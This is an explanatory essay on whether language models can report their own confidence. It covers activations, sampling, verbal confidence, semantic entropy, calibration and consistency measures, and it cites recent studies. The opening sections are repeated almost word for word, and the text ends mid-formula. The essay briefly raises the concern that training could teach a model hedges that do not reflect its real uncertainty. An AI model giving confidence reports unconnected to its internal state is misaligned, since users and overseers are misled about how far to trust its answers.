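# How reliably a language model can estimate its own internal state from its outputs

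## What a model's internal state is, and three ways to estimate it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on billions of words to predict what comes next, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. While producing an answer, the model computes many numbers that users don't see. Some of them carry information users would want, such as which other answers the model came close to giving or how likely its answer is to be right. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the model produces its reply by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that "90% sure" reflects the numbers inside.

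Researchers can compare such a reply with the model's own state or with the world. A model may pass one check and fail the other, and much of the literature is hard to follow without distinguishing the two. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how a model works.

### From text to activations to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (about sixty in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google). At each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vectors at every position and layer are the model's activations, or hidden states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mask sets the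 attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so nothing the model computes at one position depends on what comes after it.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix, which yields one score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned to produce. Lower values make the most probable token even more likely, and at T = 0 the software always picks it. When T is above 0, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the context and runs the computation again.

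Sampling a word loses information about the probabilities it was drawn from. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. In seven runs out of ten, the model adds "Sydney" to the context. The text is then the same as it would be if Sydney's probability were 0.99, and it doesn't show the 0.3 for Canberra.

### What the text preserves

The model can still recover the 0.3, because the activations at a position depend only on the model's weights (the fixed numbers it acquired in training) and the tokens up to that position. Given the same text again, the model recomputes the same activations, including the ones that put 0.3 on Canberra. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) base their experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* on this fact. They had Gemma 3 27B answer questions, then pasted each answer into a new prompt and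 asked for a confidence rating there. The activations just after the pasted answer are exactly the same as if the model had written the answer there itself.

The model's activations can therefore be recomputed from the text and the weights together, but not from the text alone. A different model reading the same transcript computes its own activations. Neither model can recover a reason why the draw produced Sydney rather than Canberra on this run, because the activations don't contain one. If the model that answered goes on to explain its choice, part of what it explains was chance.

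"The same activations" is only approximately right, because computers round numbers, and the order of addition then affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The post explains that a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0 because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The load on the server therefore affects the last digits of the results. At temperature 0, such a small difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. It can then change which token is chosen, and the two runs have different contexts from that point on.

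Recomputation fails when the text has changed. A model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function from prompt to answer, f(p) → a, and chat products create the appearance of memory by putting earlier turns back into the prompt without showing the user. If the software cuts a long conversation to fit the context window, or replaces the early part with a summary, the model computes activations for the shortened text. Anything it then outputs about its earlier state is a guess about a state it can't reproduce. The same is true if somebody has edited the transcript or a different version of the model wrote it.

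Rerunning the transcript also fails to recover the original activations when someone altered them from outside. Kumaran and colleagues added vectors to Gemma's activations at the line break after an answer, which raised or lowered its stated confidence. If the model then reads the transcript without the added vector, it computes the activations it would have had without the intervention. The transcript reflects the intervention only to the extent that the intervention changed the words.

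### Three things called "internal state"

In this literature, "internal state" refers to at least three different things, and a claim that models can or can't report their internal state is of little use unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

A model's internal state can mean what its activations represent, such as a topic, a language, or the answer to an intermediate step. An outsider needs access to the weights to measure this, and can then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs whether some property is present. A probe on its own is fairly weak evidence, since a property may be readable from the activations without the model using it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also cites several studies in which probes for truthfulness generalise poorly. Interventions provide stronger evidence.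 Kumaran and colleagues transplanted the activations that followed an answer with low stated confidence into a trial where the model had been highly confident. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the receiving trial stayed the same. Transplants between two high-confidence trials also disturbed the output, but by less, which suggests that the activations carry information specific to confidence.

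In other papers, the state is the answer distribution, the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. If the answers are short and the model exposes its token probabilities, an outsider can read the distribution directly. With longer answers, many strings can mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris, of course"), so the usual method is to sample many times and group the results by meaning. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "What is the main city of France?", where a model might give most of the probability to Paris and some to Toulouse and Marseille. The distribution is specific to the temperature and the wording of the question, so it may shift if the question is reworded.

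A model's internal state can also mean its confidence that a given answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues list the usual measures: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated samples, and verbal confidence, which is the number or phrase (such as "almost certain") the model gives when asked. Since most deployed models hide their token probabilities, asking is often the easiest option. This confidence can differ from the answer distribution, though for many purposes people treat them as the same. A model might give Sydney a probability of 0.7 and then, after writing the answer, compute a separate signal of how well it fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues report something like this in Gemma, where the activations after the answer explained a good part of the variation in verbal confidence that token probabilities did not.

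### Three routes to a self-estimate

A model could accurately estimate any of these through internal readout. The state is present in the activations, attention carries it forward to the position where the model is writing its report, and it affects the words there. Gemma's confidence ratings seem to work roughly like this. Kumaran and colleagues found that the relevant information gathers at the line break just after the answer, before the model reaches any request for a rating, and that later positions retrieve it from there. Their interventions at a single position only partly restored or disrupted the ratings, so this may be one of several mechanisms.

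A model can also infer its state from the text of the question and its own answer. For example, it might report low confidence because the question is about an obscure television station or because its answer is full of hedges. Such estimates can be quite good, but they use no information that only the first model has, so a second model could make them from the same transcript. Yona and colleagues worry that a model could learn in training to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare. Its answers would then read like honest reports but have no connection to its own uncertainty.

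Another method is to compare repeated outputs. A researcher asks the model the same question, say, fifty times, and the model or a short script then describes the spread of the answers. This requires no access to activations, and anyone can check the behaviour on which the estimate is based.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested how well models describe the distribution of their own answers. They call a summary ideal if it carries as much information about the model's next answer as a set of sampled answers does. To score a summary, they draw a fresh answer, hide one word of it, and have a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading fifty sampled answers. A summary scores better when the two sets of guesses are closer. On 1,000 open questions, the score ranked a good summary above one with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and above one that left out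 some possibilities 94.2% of the time. A language model acting as judge got 47.9% on the second, harder comparison. By this score, the reasoning models of spring 2025 did poorly when they described their distributions directly, but summaries were faithful when the model sampled answers first and then summarised them.

The set-up of an experiment doesn't show how a model is estimating its state. A model that is given its own transcript recomputes its activations as it rereads, so it may be reading out the recomputed state, or it may be inferring from the words like any other reader. The two look the same from outside, and much of the experimental work on self-reports is an attempt to tell them apart.

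### Matching the state and matching the world

Report consistency is the agreement between a self-report and the state or behaviour it describes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give a general way to write it down. They start from a consistency function φ, which takes several inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the model's outputs y₁, …, yₙ and returns a higher value the better the outputs fit together. A consistent model is one for which the expected value is high:

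E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ], with each yᵢ drawn from the model's outputs for xᵢ

For self-reports, one of the pairs is a question about the model and its reply, and the rest form a set D of ordinary instances. Suppose the reply is "I would refuse this request but not that one". Run both requests. In the convention they mostly use, φ is 0 if the behaviour fits the description and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody needs to decide whether refusing was right. (A model can also satisfy some functions of this kind trivially, for instance by being so guarded that it never contradicts itself, which becomes a problem once φ serves as a training objective.)

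Their calibration version looks similar and is different in kind. Before answering a question, the model states a probability q that it will get the answer right. It then answers N times, and aᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not:

φ = score( q, (a₁ + … + a_N) / N )

Here "score" is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected result to whoever states the true probability. The method still checks a self-description against behaviour, but the aᵢ have to come from somebody who knows the answer, and Pres and colleagues note that the model can't compute them itself. If we replace "answer i is correct" with "answer i is the same as the one I am reporting on", we no longer need an outside source of truth, and the method tests only whether the reports are consistent.

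For ordinary prose, *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a graded measure:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ | decisiveness of assertion n − the model's confidence in assertion n |

"Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two assertions, and the second is less decisive. F reaches 1 when the decisiveness of every assertion exactly matches the model's confidence in it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses essentially the same formula under the name "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, for a measure that compares expressed confidence with whether the answer was correct.

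In the Australia example, the model puts a probability of 0.7 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra. If it outputs "I am 70% sure it is Sydney", the report matches the answer distribution and F = 1. But the report is badly wrong about the world. The capital is Canberra, so the right probability for Sydney is 0 and the squared error is 0.49. If the model instead outputs "I am 30% sure it is Sydney", the squared error drops to 0.09, but F falls to 0.6 because the model's answer distribution still gives Sydney 70%.

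The same model could also be asked the calibration question from Pres and colleagues: how likely are you to answer this correctly? The right reply is 30%, because three in ten samples will be Canberra. If the capital were Sydney, the right reply would be 70%, even though the answer distribution would be the same. Even perfect knowledge of that distribution is therefore not enough to determine the right reply.

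This is why Yona and colleagues think matching the state is the more tractable goal. A model that answers with 0.6 confidence only has to detect that confidence, which is already present in the system, and put it into words. It doesn't have to find out whether the answer is true. The user learns something useful whether or not the answer is true, since "I'm fairly unsure" then means that the model might well answer differently if asked again. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tuning a model's hedges to fit its existing uncertainty and leaving correctness to the rest of its training. I find no fault in this argument, but it is limited.

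## What a model's internal state is, and three ways to estimate it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on billions of words to predict what comes next, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. While producing an answer, the program computes many numbers that users don't see. Some of them relate to things a user would like to know, such as which other answers the model came close to giving or how likely its answer is to be right. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the model produces its reply by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the words "90% sure" correspond closely to the numbers inside.

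Researchers can compare such a reply with the model's own state or with the world. A model may pass one check and fail the other, and much of the literature is hard to follow without a clear distinction between the two. Explaining that distinction requires some detail about how a model works.

### From text to activations to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (about sixty in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google). At each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mask sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so nothing the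 model computes at one position depends on the tokens after it. The vectors at every position and layer are the model's activations, or hidden states.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix, which yields one score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

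T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned to produce, and lower values make the most probable token more likely. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token. At any temperature above 0 it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The software then adds the token to the context and repeats the computation.

Sampling a token discards information about the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. In about seven runs in ten, "Sydney" is added to the context, but the text doesn't show whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.99, or that Canberra had a probability of 0.3.

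### What the text preserves

The model hasn't entirely lost the 0.3, because the activations at a position depend only on the model's weights (the fixed numbers it acquired in training) and the tokens up to that position. Given the same text again, the model recomputes the same activations, including the ones that put 0.3 on Canberra. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) base their experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* on this fact. They had Gemma 3 27B answer questions in one phase, then pasted each answer into a new prompt in another and asked the model to rate its confidence. The activations just after the pasted answer are exactly those the model would have had just after writing it.

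The model's activations can therefore be recomputed from the text and the weights together, but not from the text alone. A different model reading the same transcript computes its own activations. Neither model can recover why the draw produced Sydney rather than Canberra on this run, because the activations don't record a reason, so if the model goes on to explain its choice, part of what it explains was chance.

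"The same activations" needs a small qualification, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The post uses this to explain why a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so the load on the server can change the last digits of the activations. At temperature 0, a difference that small matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. It can then change which token is chosen, and the two runs have different contexts from that point on.

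Recomputation fails when the text has changed, because a model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model as a function from prompt to answer, f(p) → a. Chat products create the appearance of memory by silently putting earlier turns back into the prompt. If the software cuts a long conversation to fit the context window, or replaces the early part with a summary, the model computes activations for the shortened text, and anything it outputs about its earlier state is a guess. The same is true if somebody has edited the transcript or a different version of the model wrote it.

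It also fails when someone altered the original activations from outside. Kumaran and colleagues raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence by adding vectors to its activations at the line break after an answer. When the model processes the transcript again without such a vector, it computes the activations it would have had without the intervention. The intervention shows up in the transcript only to the extent that it changed the words.

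### Three things called "internal state"

"Internal state" means at least three different things in this literature, and a claim that models can or can't report their internal state is of little use unless we know which meaning is intended.

A model's internal state can mean what its activations represent, such as a topic, a language, or the answer to an intermediate step. An outsider needs access to the weights to measure this, and can then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs whether some property is present. A probe alone is fairly weak evidence because it may detect a property that the model doesn't use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also cites several studies in which probes for truthfulness generalise poorly. Interventions give stronger evidence. Kumaran and colleagues transplanted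 the activations that followed an answer with low stated confidence into a trial where the model had been highly confident. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the receiving trial were unchanged. Transplants between two high-confidence trials also disturbed the output, but by less, which suggests that the vectors carry information specific to confidence.

In other papers, the state is the answer distribution, the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. If the answers are short and the model's token probabilities are available, an outsider can read the distribution directly. Longer answers are harder to measure because many strings can express the same answer ("Paris", "It's Paris, of course"), so the usual method is to sample many times and group the results by meaning. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the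 example of a question about the main city of France, where a model might put most of its probability on Paris and some on Toulouse and Marseille. The distribution is specific to the question's wording and the temperature, so rewording the question may change it.

Internal state can also mean confidence that a given answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues list the usual measures, which are the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated samples, and verbal confidence, where the model is asked for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". Token probabilities are unavailable for most deployed models, so asking is often the easiest option. This confidence can differ from the answer distribution, though for many purposes people treat them as the same. A model might give Sydney a probability of 0.7 and then, after writing the answer, compute a separate signal of how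 well it fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues report something like this in Gemma, where activations after the answer explained a good part of the variation in verbal confidence that token probabilities did not.

### Three routes to a self-estimate

One way a model could output an accurate estimate of any of these is internal readout. The state is present in the activations, attention carries it forward to the position where the model is writing its report, and it influences the words there. Gemma's confidence ratings seem to work roughly like this. Kumaran and colleagues found that the relevant information gathers at the line break just after the answer, before any request for a rating appears, and that later positions retrieve it from there. Their interventions at a single position only partly restored or disrupted the ratings, so this may be one mechanism among several.

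A model can also infer its state from the transcript. For example, it might report low confidence because the question is about an obscure television station or because its answer is full of hedges. Such an estimate can be quite good, but a second model could make the same one from the same transcript, because it uses no information that only the first model has. Yona and colleagues worry that a model could learn in training to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare. Its hedges would then read like honest reports but have no connection to its own uncertainty.

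Another way to estimate the state is to compare repeated outputs. A researcher asks the model the same question fifty times, and the model or a short script describes the spread of answers. This requires no access to activations, and anyone can check the behaviour the estimate is based on.

Kirchhof and colleagues compared this last method with direct self-description. They call a summary ideal if it carries as much information about the model's next answer as a set of sampled answers does. To test a summary, they draw a fresh answer, hide one word of it, and have a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading fifty samples. The closer the two sets of guesses, the better the summary. On 1,000 open questions, their score ranked a good summary above one with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and above one that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the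 time. A language model acting as judge got the second comparison right 47.9% of the time. By this measure, even the reasoning models of spring 2025 did poorly when they had to describe their distributions directly, but summaries were faithful when the model sampled answers first and then summarised them.

The set-up of an experiment doesn't show how a model estimates its internal state. A model given its own transcript may infer the state from the words, as any other reader would, or it may read out the state directly, since rereading recomputes its activations. The two look the same from outside, so separate experiments are needed to tell them apart.

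### Matching the state and matching the world

Report consistency is the agreement between a self-report and the state or behaviour it describes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give a general way to write it down. They start from a consistency function φ, which takes several inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the model's outputs y₁, …, yₙ and returns a higher value the better the outputs fit together. The more consistent the model, the higher the expected value:

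E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ], where each yᵢ is a random draw from the model's outputs for xᵢ

For self-reports, one of the pairs is a question about the model and its reply, and the rest form a set D of ordinary instances. Suppose the reply is "I would refuse this request but not that one". Run both requests. In the convention they mostly use, φ is 0 if the behaviour fits the description and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody needs to decide whether refusing was right. (A model can also satisfy some functions of this kind trivially, for instance by being so guarded that it never contradicts itself, which becomes a problem once φ serves as a training objective.)

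Their calibration version looks similar and is different in kind. Before answering a question, the model states a probability q that it will get the answer right. It then answers N times, and aᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not:

φ = score( q, (a₁ + … + a_N) / N )

Here "score" is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The function still compares a self-description with behaviour, but the aᵢ have to come from somebody who knows the answer, and Pres and colleagues note that the model can't compute them itself. If q is instead the chance that a new sample repeats a given answer, and aᵢ is 1 whenever sample i repeats it, the function no longer needs anyone to supply the correct answers and tests only report consistency.

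For ordinary prose, *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a graded measure:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ | decisiveness of assertion n − the model's confidence in assertion n |

"Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two assertions, and the one about his birth is less decisive. F reaches 1 when the firmness of each assertion's wording exactly matches the model's confidence in it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses essentially the same formula under the name "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a different measure, which compares expressed confidence with whether the answer is correct.

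In the Australia example, the model puts probability 0.7 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra. If it outputs "I am 70% sure it is Sydney", the report matches the answer distribution, so F = 1. But the report is badly wrong about the world. The capital is Canberra, so the right probability for Sydney is 0 and the squared error is 0.49. If the model instead outputs "I am 30% sure it is Sydney", the squared error drops to 0.09, but F falls to 0.6 because the model's actual probability for Sydney is 0.7.

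Suppose we ask the same model the calibration question from Pres and colleagues, which is how likely it is to answer correctly. It will answer Canberra in three samples out of ten, so the correct reply is 30%. If the capital were Sydney, the correct reply would be 70%, even though the model's answer distribution would be the same. Even perfect knowledge of that distribution is therefore not enough to determine which reply is correct.

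This is roughly why Yona and colleagues think matching the state is the more tractable goal. A model with 0.6 confidence in an answer only has to detect that confidence, which is already present in the system, and put it into words. It doesn't have to establish whether the answer is true. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation, tuning a model's hedges to fit its existing uncertainty and leaving correctness to the rest of its training. The argument shows that the target exists inside the model, but whether the model can access it is an empirical question. Yona and colleagues grant that current models tend to sound sure even when their answers vary. Even perfect reports wouldn't help with an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the model would accurately report that it is certain.

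Two numbers summarise how a model's confidence relates to whether its answers are right over many questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a confidence level p and the share of answers at that level that are right, or E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ] with Y = 1 for a right answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Yona and colleagues observe that if a model attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the main set-up of Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's verbal confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

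Neither calibration error nor AUROC measures the model's internal state. If a developer finds that answers marked "90% sure" are right 60% of the time and rescales the stated figures to correct this, calibration error falls. AUROC stays the same as long as the order of the figures is unchanged, and the figures may well match the answer distribution less closely. Ranking is harder to improve than calibration. Yona and colleagues review studies in which AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. It had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, along with the doubtful wrong ones, to reduce errors to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss of correct answers was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards.

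## Estimating confidence from repeated answers

Counting how often a model gives each answer to a repeated question provides an estimate of its answer distribution. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) treats the resulting figure as the model's internal confidence. The figure is a good estimate of the answer distribution, apart from sampling error. Whether it also predicts correctness depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

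### Sampling, grouping and counting

A script sends the question to the model k times at a temperature above 0. Each request starts a fresh context, so no answer can influence another (answers that a model writes one after the other in a single context aren't independent). A second program then puts answers with the same meaning into one group. Sample agreement, which the literature often calls self-consistency, is the share of answers that match a reference answer â:

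A = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[ aᵢ means the same as â ]

The reference is usually the most common answer, though Ni and colleagues use the answer the model gives at temperature 0. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account. If group c contains n_c of the k answers, its share is p_c = n_c / k, and

H = − Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one. Agreement is 0.7. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. Agreement stays at 0.7 however the other three answers are grouped, but entropy drops to 0.61 if those three match each other and rises to 0.94 if they all differ.

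Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If seven of the ten answers agree, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, and a 95% interval for the underlying probability runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. Ten samples can distinguish a model that almost always gives one answer from a model that is guessing, but not a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.8. With 100 samples, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Agreement with the most common answer also tends to be slightly too high, because which answer is most common depends partly on chance.

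### From majority votes to semantic entropy

The agreement formula goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues. To improve accuracy, they sampled several chains of reasoning and kept the most common final answer. The share of samples that gave that answer can also serve as a confidence score, without further sampling. Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, which a program can compare exactly.

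In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar extended the idea to free text. In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.33, because the first two strings mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. They group two answers together if each entails the other, given the question, as judged by a small model trained on pairs of sentences. Their original estimator adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, so it requires access to those probabilities.

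Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the version with plain counts in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because they needed it for GPT-4, and found that it worked about as well. They also tested six open models on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations, and 0.698 for P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score.

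Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change when the model is sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a closely related one. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes every time.

### Grouping, temperature, length and cost

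Grouping introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found their equivalence test right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, and it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers didn't conflict. In the example with ten answers, splitting the group of seven into four and three would lower agreement from 0.7 to 0.4 and raise entropy from 0.80 to 1.28. Wrongly merging groups can raise agreement and lowers entropy, which hides real disagreement.

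Agreement also depends on the temperature. If each answer is a single token, a model that assigns Sydney a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 assigns it 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2, so agreement figures from different temperatures are not comparable. Kuhn and colleagues report that temperature can greatly affect how well entropy predicts errors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, found that the details of sampling made little difference. Users can't always set the temperature themselves. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had to use the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5 because the service they used rejected an explicit temperature.

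Long answers are hard to compare directly because two biographies of the same person hardly ever mean the same thing as a whole. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work either, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their career. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy across these answers and the original claim predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

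*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses a simpler test for biographies, sampling several and counting how many entail each claim. For two small models, this gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for P(True). But a low score for a claim is ambiguous, because the other biographies may contradict the claim or just leave it out.

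Most of the computation goes into generating the answers. Ten samples of a one-line answer take little computation, but each sample from a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers) includes the whole chain. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. Wang and Stengel-Eskin put the share of computation used by the entailment model, which groups the answers, below 1%. They also found that 100 samples barely improved on ten for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. Repeated answers share much of their text, and *Decoding Memories* (2025) uses this to generate the samples up to three times faster without detecting fewer errors.

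Ni and colleagues avoid repeated sampling at the time of use by training a small add-on to predict, from the activations at the end of the question, how much twenty sampled answers would agree. They then train it on 1,000 answers marked right or wrong to bring its predictions closer to the model's actual accuracy. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got from more than 560,000 marked examples. The result suggests that the activations contain information about the spread of answers before the model writes any, although the add-on also modifies the activations it reads.

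### Comparison with other confidence signals

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness better than the confidence a model states. Ni and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that agreement was the best signal that required no training, though it overestimated accuracy. Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hard factual questions. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.75 for both models, while the percentages they stated for a list of their best guesses had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.57, respectively. The probability of the answer's tokens had higher AUROCs, 0.80 and 0.77, but this measure works only for short answers with one standard form.

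Reasoning models show a different pattern. Del and colleagues tested three of them on 17 tasks and obtained these average AUROCs:

| Tasks | Verbal confidence, 1 sample | Verbal confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Mean of both signals, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
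| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

With two samples, agreement is at a disadvantage to verbal confidence because it can take only two values, 0.5 and 1. With eight samples, it still does worse on average, although it does better on law questions and competition mathematics. Averaging agreement with verbal confidence over two samples works better than either signal alone over eight. The two signals must therefore carry partly different information, and a user who can draw a second sample would do better to use both.

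Meyer and colleagues found a wider gap between verbal confidence and agreement across samples on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.765 for agreement with three further samples. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.937 and 0.790. The models made only nine and eight errors respectively, so these figures are imprecise, and the researchers couldn't tell whether averaging the two signals helps.

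The studies disagree partly because they drew different numbers of samples. Agreement between answers did best in the studies that drew ten or twenty, and worst in those that drew two or three. Reasoning also seems to matter. When Del and colleagues ran one model at high and low reasoning effort with the same token budget, agreement was markedly weaker at high effort, while verbal confidence remained strong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement on mathematics problems from 0.952 to 0.918 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.956 to 0.939 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Agreement was still the strongest single signal in that study, but the comparison didn't include stated percentages.

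Scores on multiple-choice tests need separate treatment, because lucky guesses limit how well any confidence signal can separate correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, and agreement among its repeated answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.605. Althoubi estimates that more than half of those correct answers were guesses, which would limit even an ideal signal to 0.735.

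### What the spread of answers measures

Repeated sampling measures how concentrated the answer distribution is. Concentration predicts correctness only if the model's wrong answers vary between samples, as they often do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for a date and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Agreement is one in three, so a user would rightly distrust the answer. If the model had given the same wrong date each time, agreement would have been 1 and the entropy 0. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude more generally that techniques for detecting hallucinations detect consistency, not correctness.

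Answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Part of the agreement came from the model's preference for certain positions in the list. The agreement accurately described how the model behaved on the original prompt, but it was much weaker evidence for the chosen answer than it appeared.

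Reasoning makes wrong answers vary less. Althoubi measures this by the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

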